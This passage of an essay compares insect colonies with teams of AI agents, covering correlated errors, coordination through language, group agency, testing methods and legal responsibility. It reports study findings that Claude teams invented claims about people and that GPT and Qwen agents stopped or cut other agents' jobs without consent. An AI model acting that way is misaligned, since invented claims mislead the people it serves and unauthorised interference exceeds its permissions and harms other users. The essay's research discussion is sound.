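Copies of one model are likely to make correlated errors because they have the same training, and giving them the same information strengthens the correlation. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road, even though journeys on the other road were long. People's choices varied more.

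*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the effect of shared information from that of the agents' general tendencies. Groups of nine agents chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine chose the larger service, they completed only six of the eight possible jobs. The researchers gave all the agents in a group the same random number or gave each agent a different one. With two of the models, agents chose the larger service about as often in one condition as in the other, but groups completed markedly different numbers of jobs depending on whether their members shared a number. Someone who recorded only how often individual agents chose each service would miss this difference.

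Agents can share more through language than insects can through a dance or a crowd. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) contrasts biological groups, which use simple signals, with agents that understand tasks and coordinate in words. Agents can therefore vote on several connected questions and run into the discursive dilemma, which scouts do not face. List and Pettit's argument for group minds, which does not apply to colonies, could apply to some teams of agents.

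Language also lets agents pass on claims that have no basis. A recruited bee inspects the site herself, but an agent may be unable to check what another agent tells it. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests of group orders and bookings, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included at least one invented claim about a person. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were invented, though it was one of the two Claude models tested.

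Colonies and groups of AI agents also differ in how much their members' interests align. Workers in a colony depend on the same queen and usually benefit from a good nest. Agents that serve different people have no such common interest, and even copies of one model can have conflicting instructions. In the shared-budget test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but the people whose jobs were stopped had reason to complain. Moen objects that strategic behaviour can make a group a poor fit for the intentional stance, and this objection is stronger for agents with conflicting goals than for colonies.

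Perhaps the most important difference is that natural selection has acted on whole colonies, so scouts can safely follow their own rules without knowing anything about the overall decision. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, so there is no comparable reason to expect agents that each do their own job to produce a good result together.

### What follows for testing and responsibility

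The ant experiment with automatic doors shows that a group can rank two options even though no member has compared them. This result does not depend on the members being insects, so a developer cannot rule out a group-level preference by finding that no individual agent has it. But we cannot assume from the success of colonies that a leaderless group of AI agents will choose well, or that a group will cancel out its members' biases. Ants in a colony seem to avoid the decoy's influence because most of them see only one nest, while AI agents often all receive the full list of options.

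For studying groups of AI agents, the methods used on colonies may be more useful than the results. Developers could restrict each agent to information about one option, as the doors did in the colony experiments, or add a decoy, swap the options midway and remove the best-informed agents. If the group still ranked the options the same way, that would be evidence that the ranking belonged to the group. Developers would also need to vary the number of agents, how they communicate and whether they are copies of one model. These tests are worth doing whether or not the group counts as an agent.

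Calling a colony or a group of AI agents an agent would not by itself make it responsible for what it does. List argues that both companies and AI systems can leave a "responsibility gap", in which the blame we can fairly assign to individuals falls short of the harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

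List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply, argues that requiring moral agency is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill the gap only if we already have good grounds for holding groups responsible.

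Much of the responsibility can stay with people in either case. List holds that people may be responsible for a system because they operated, authorised or designed it. For a team of agents, design includes deciding which agent does what. If a hospital used a program like those the sepsis teams built, it would be no excuse that each agent had done its part, or that the model had behaved well when tested alone. Somebody chose to divide the work so that no agent had to check the whole, and could have tested the team before relying on it.
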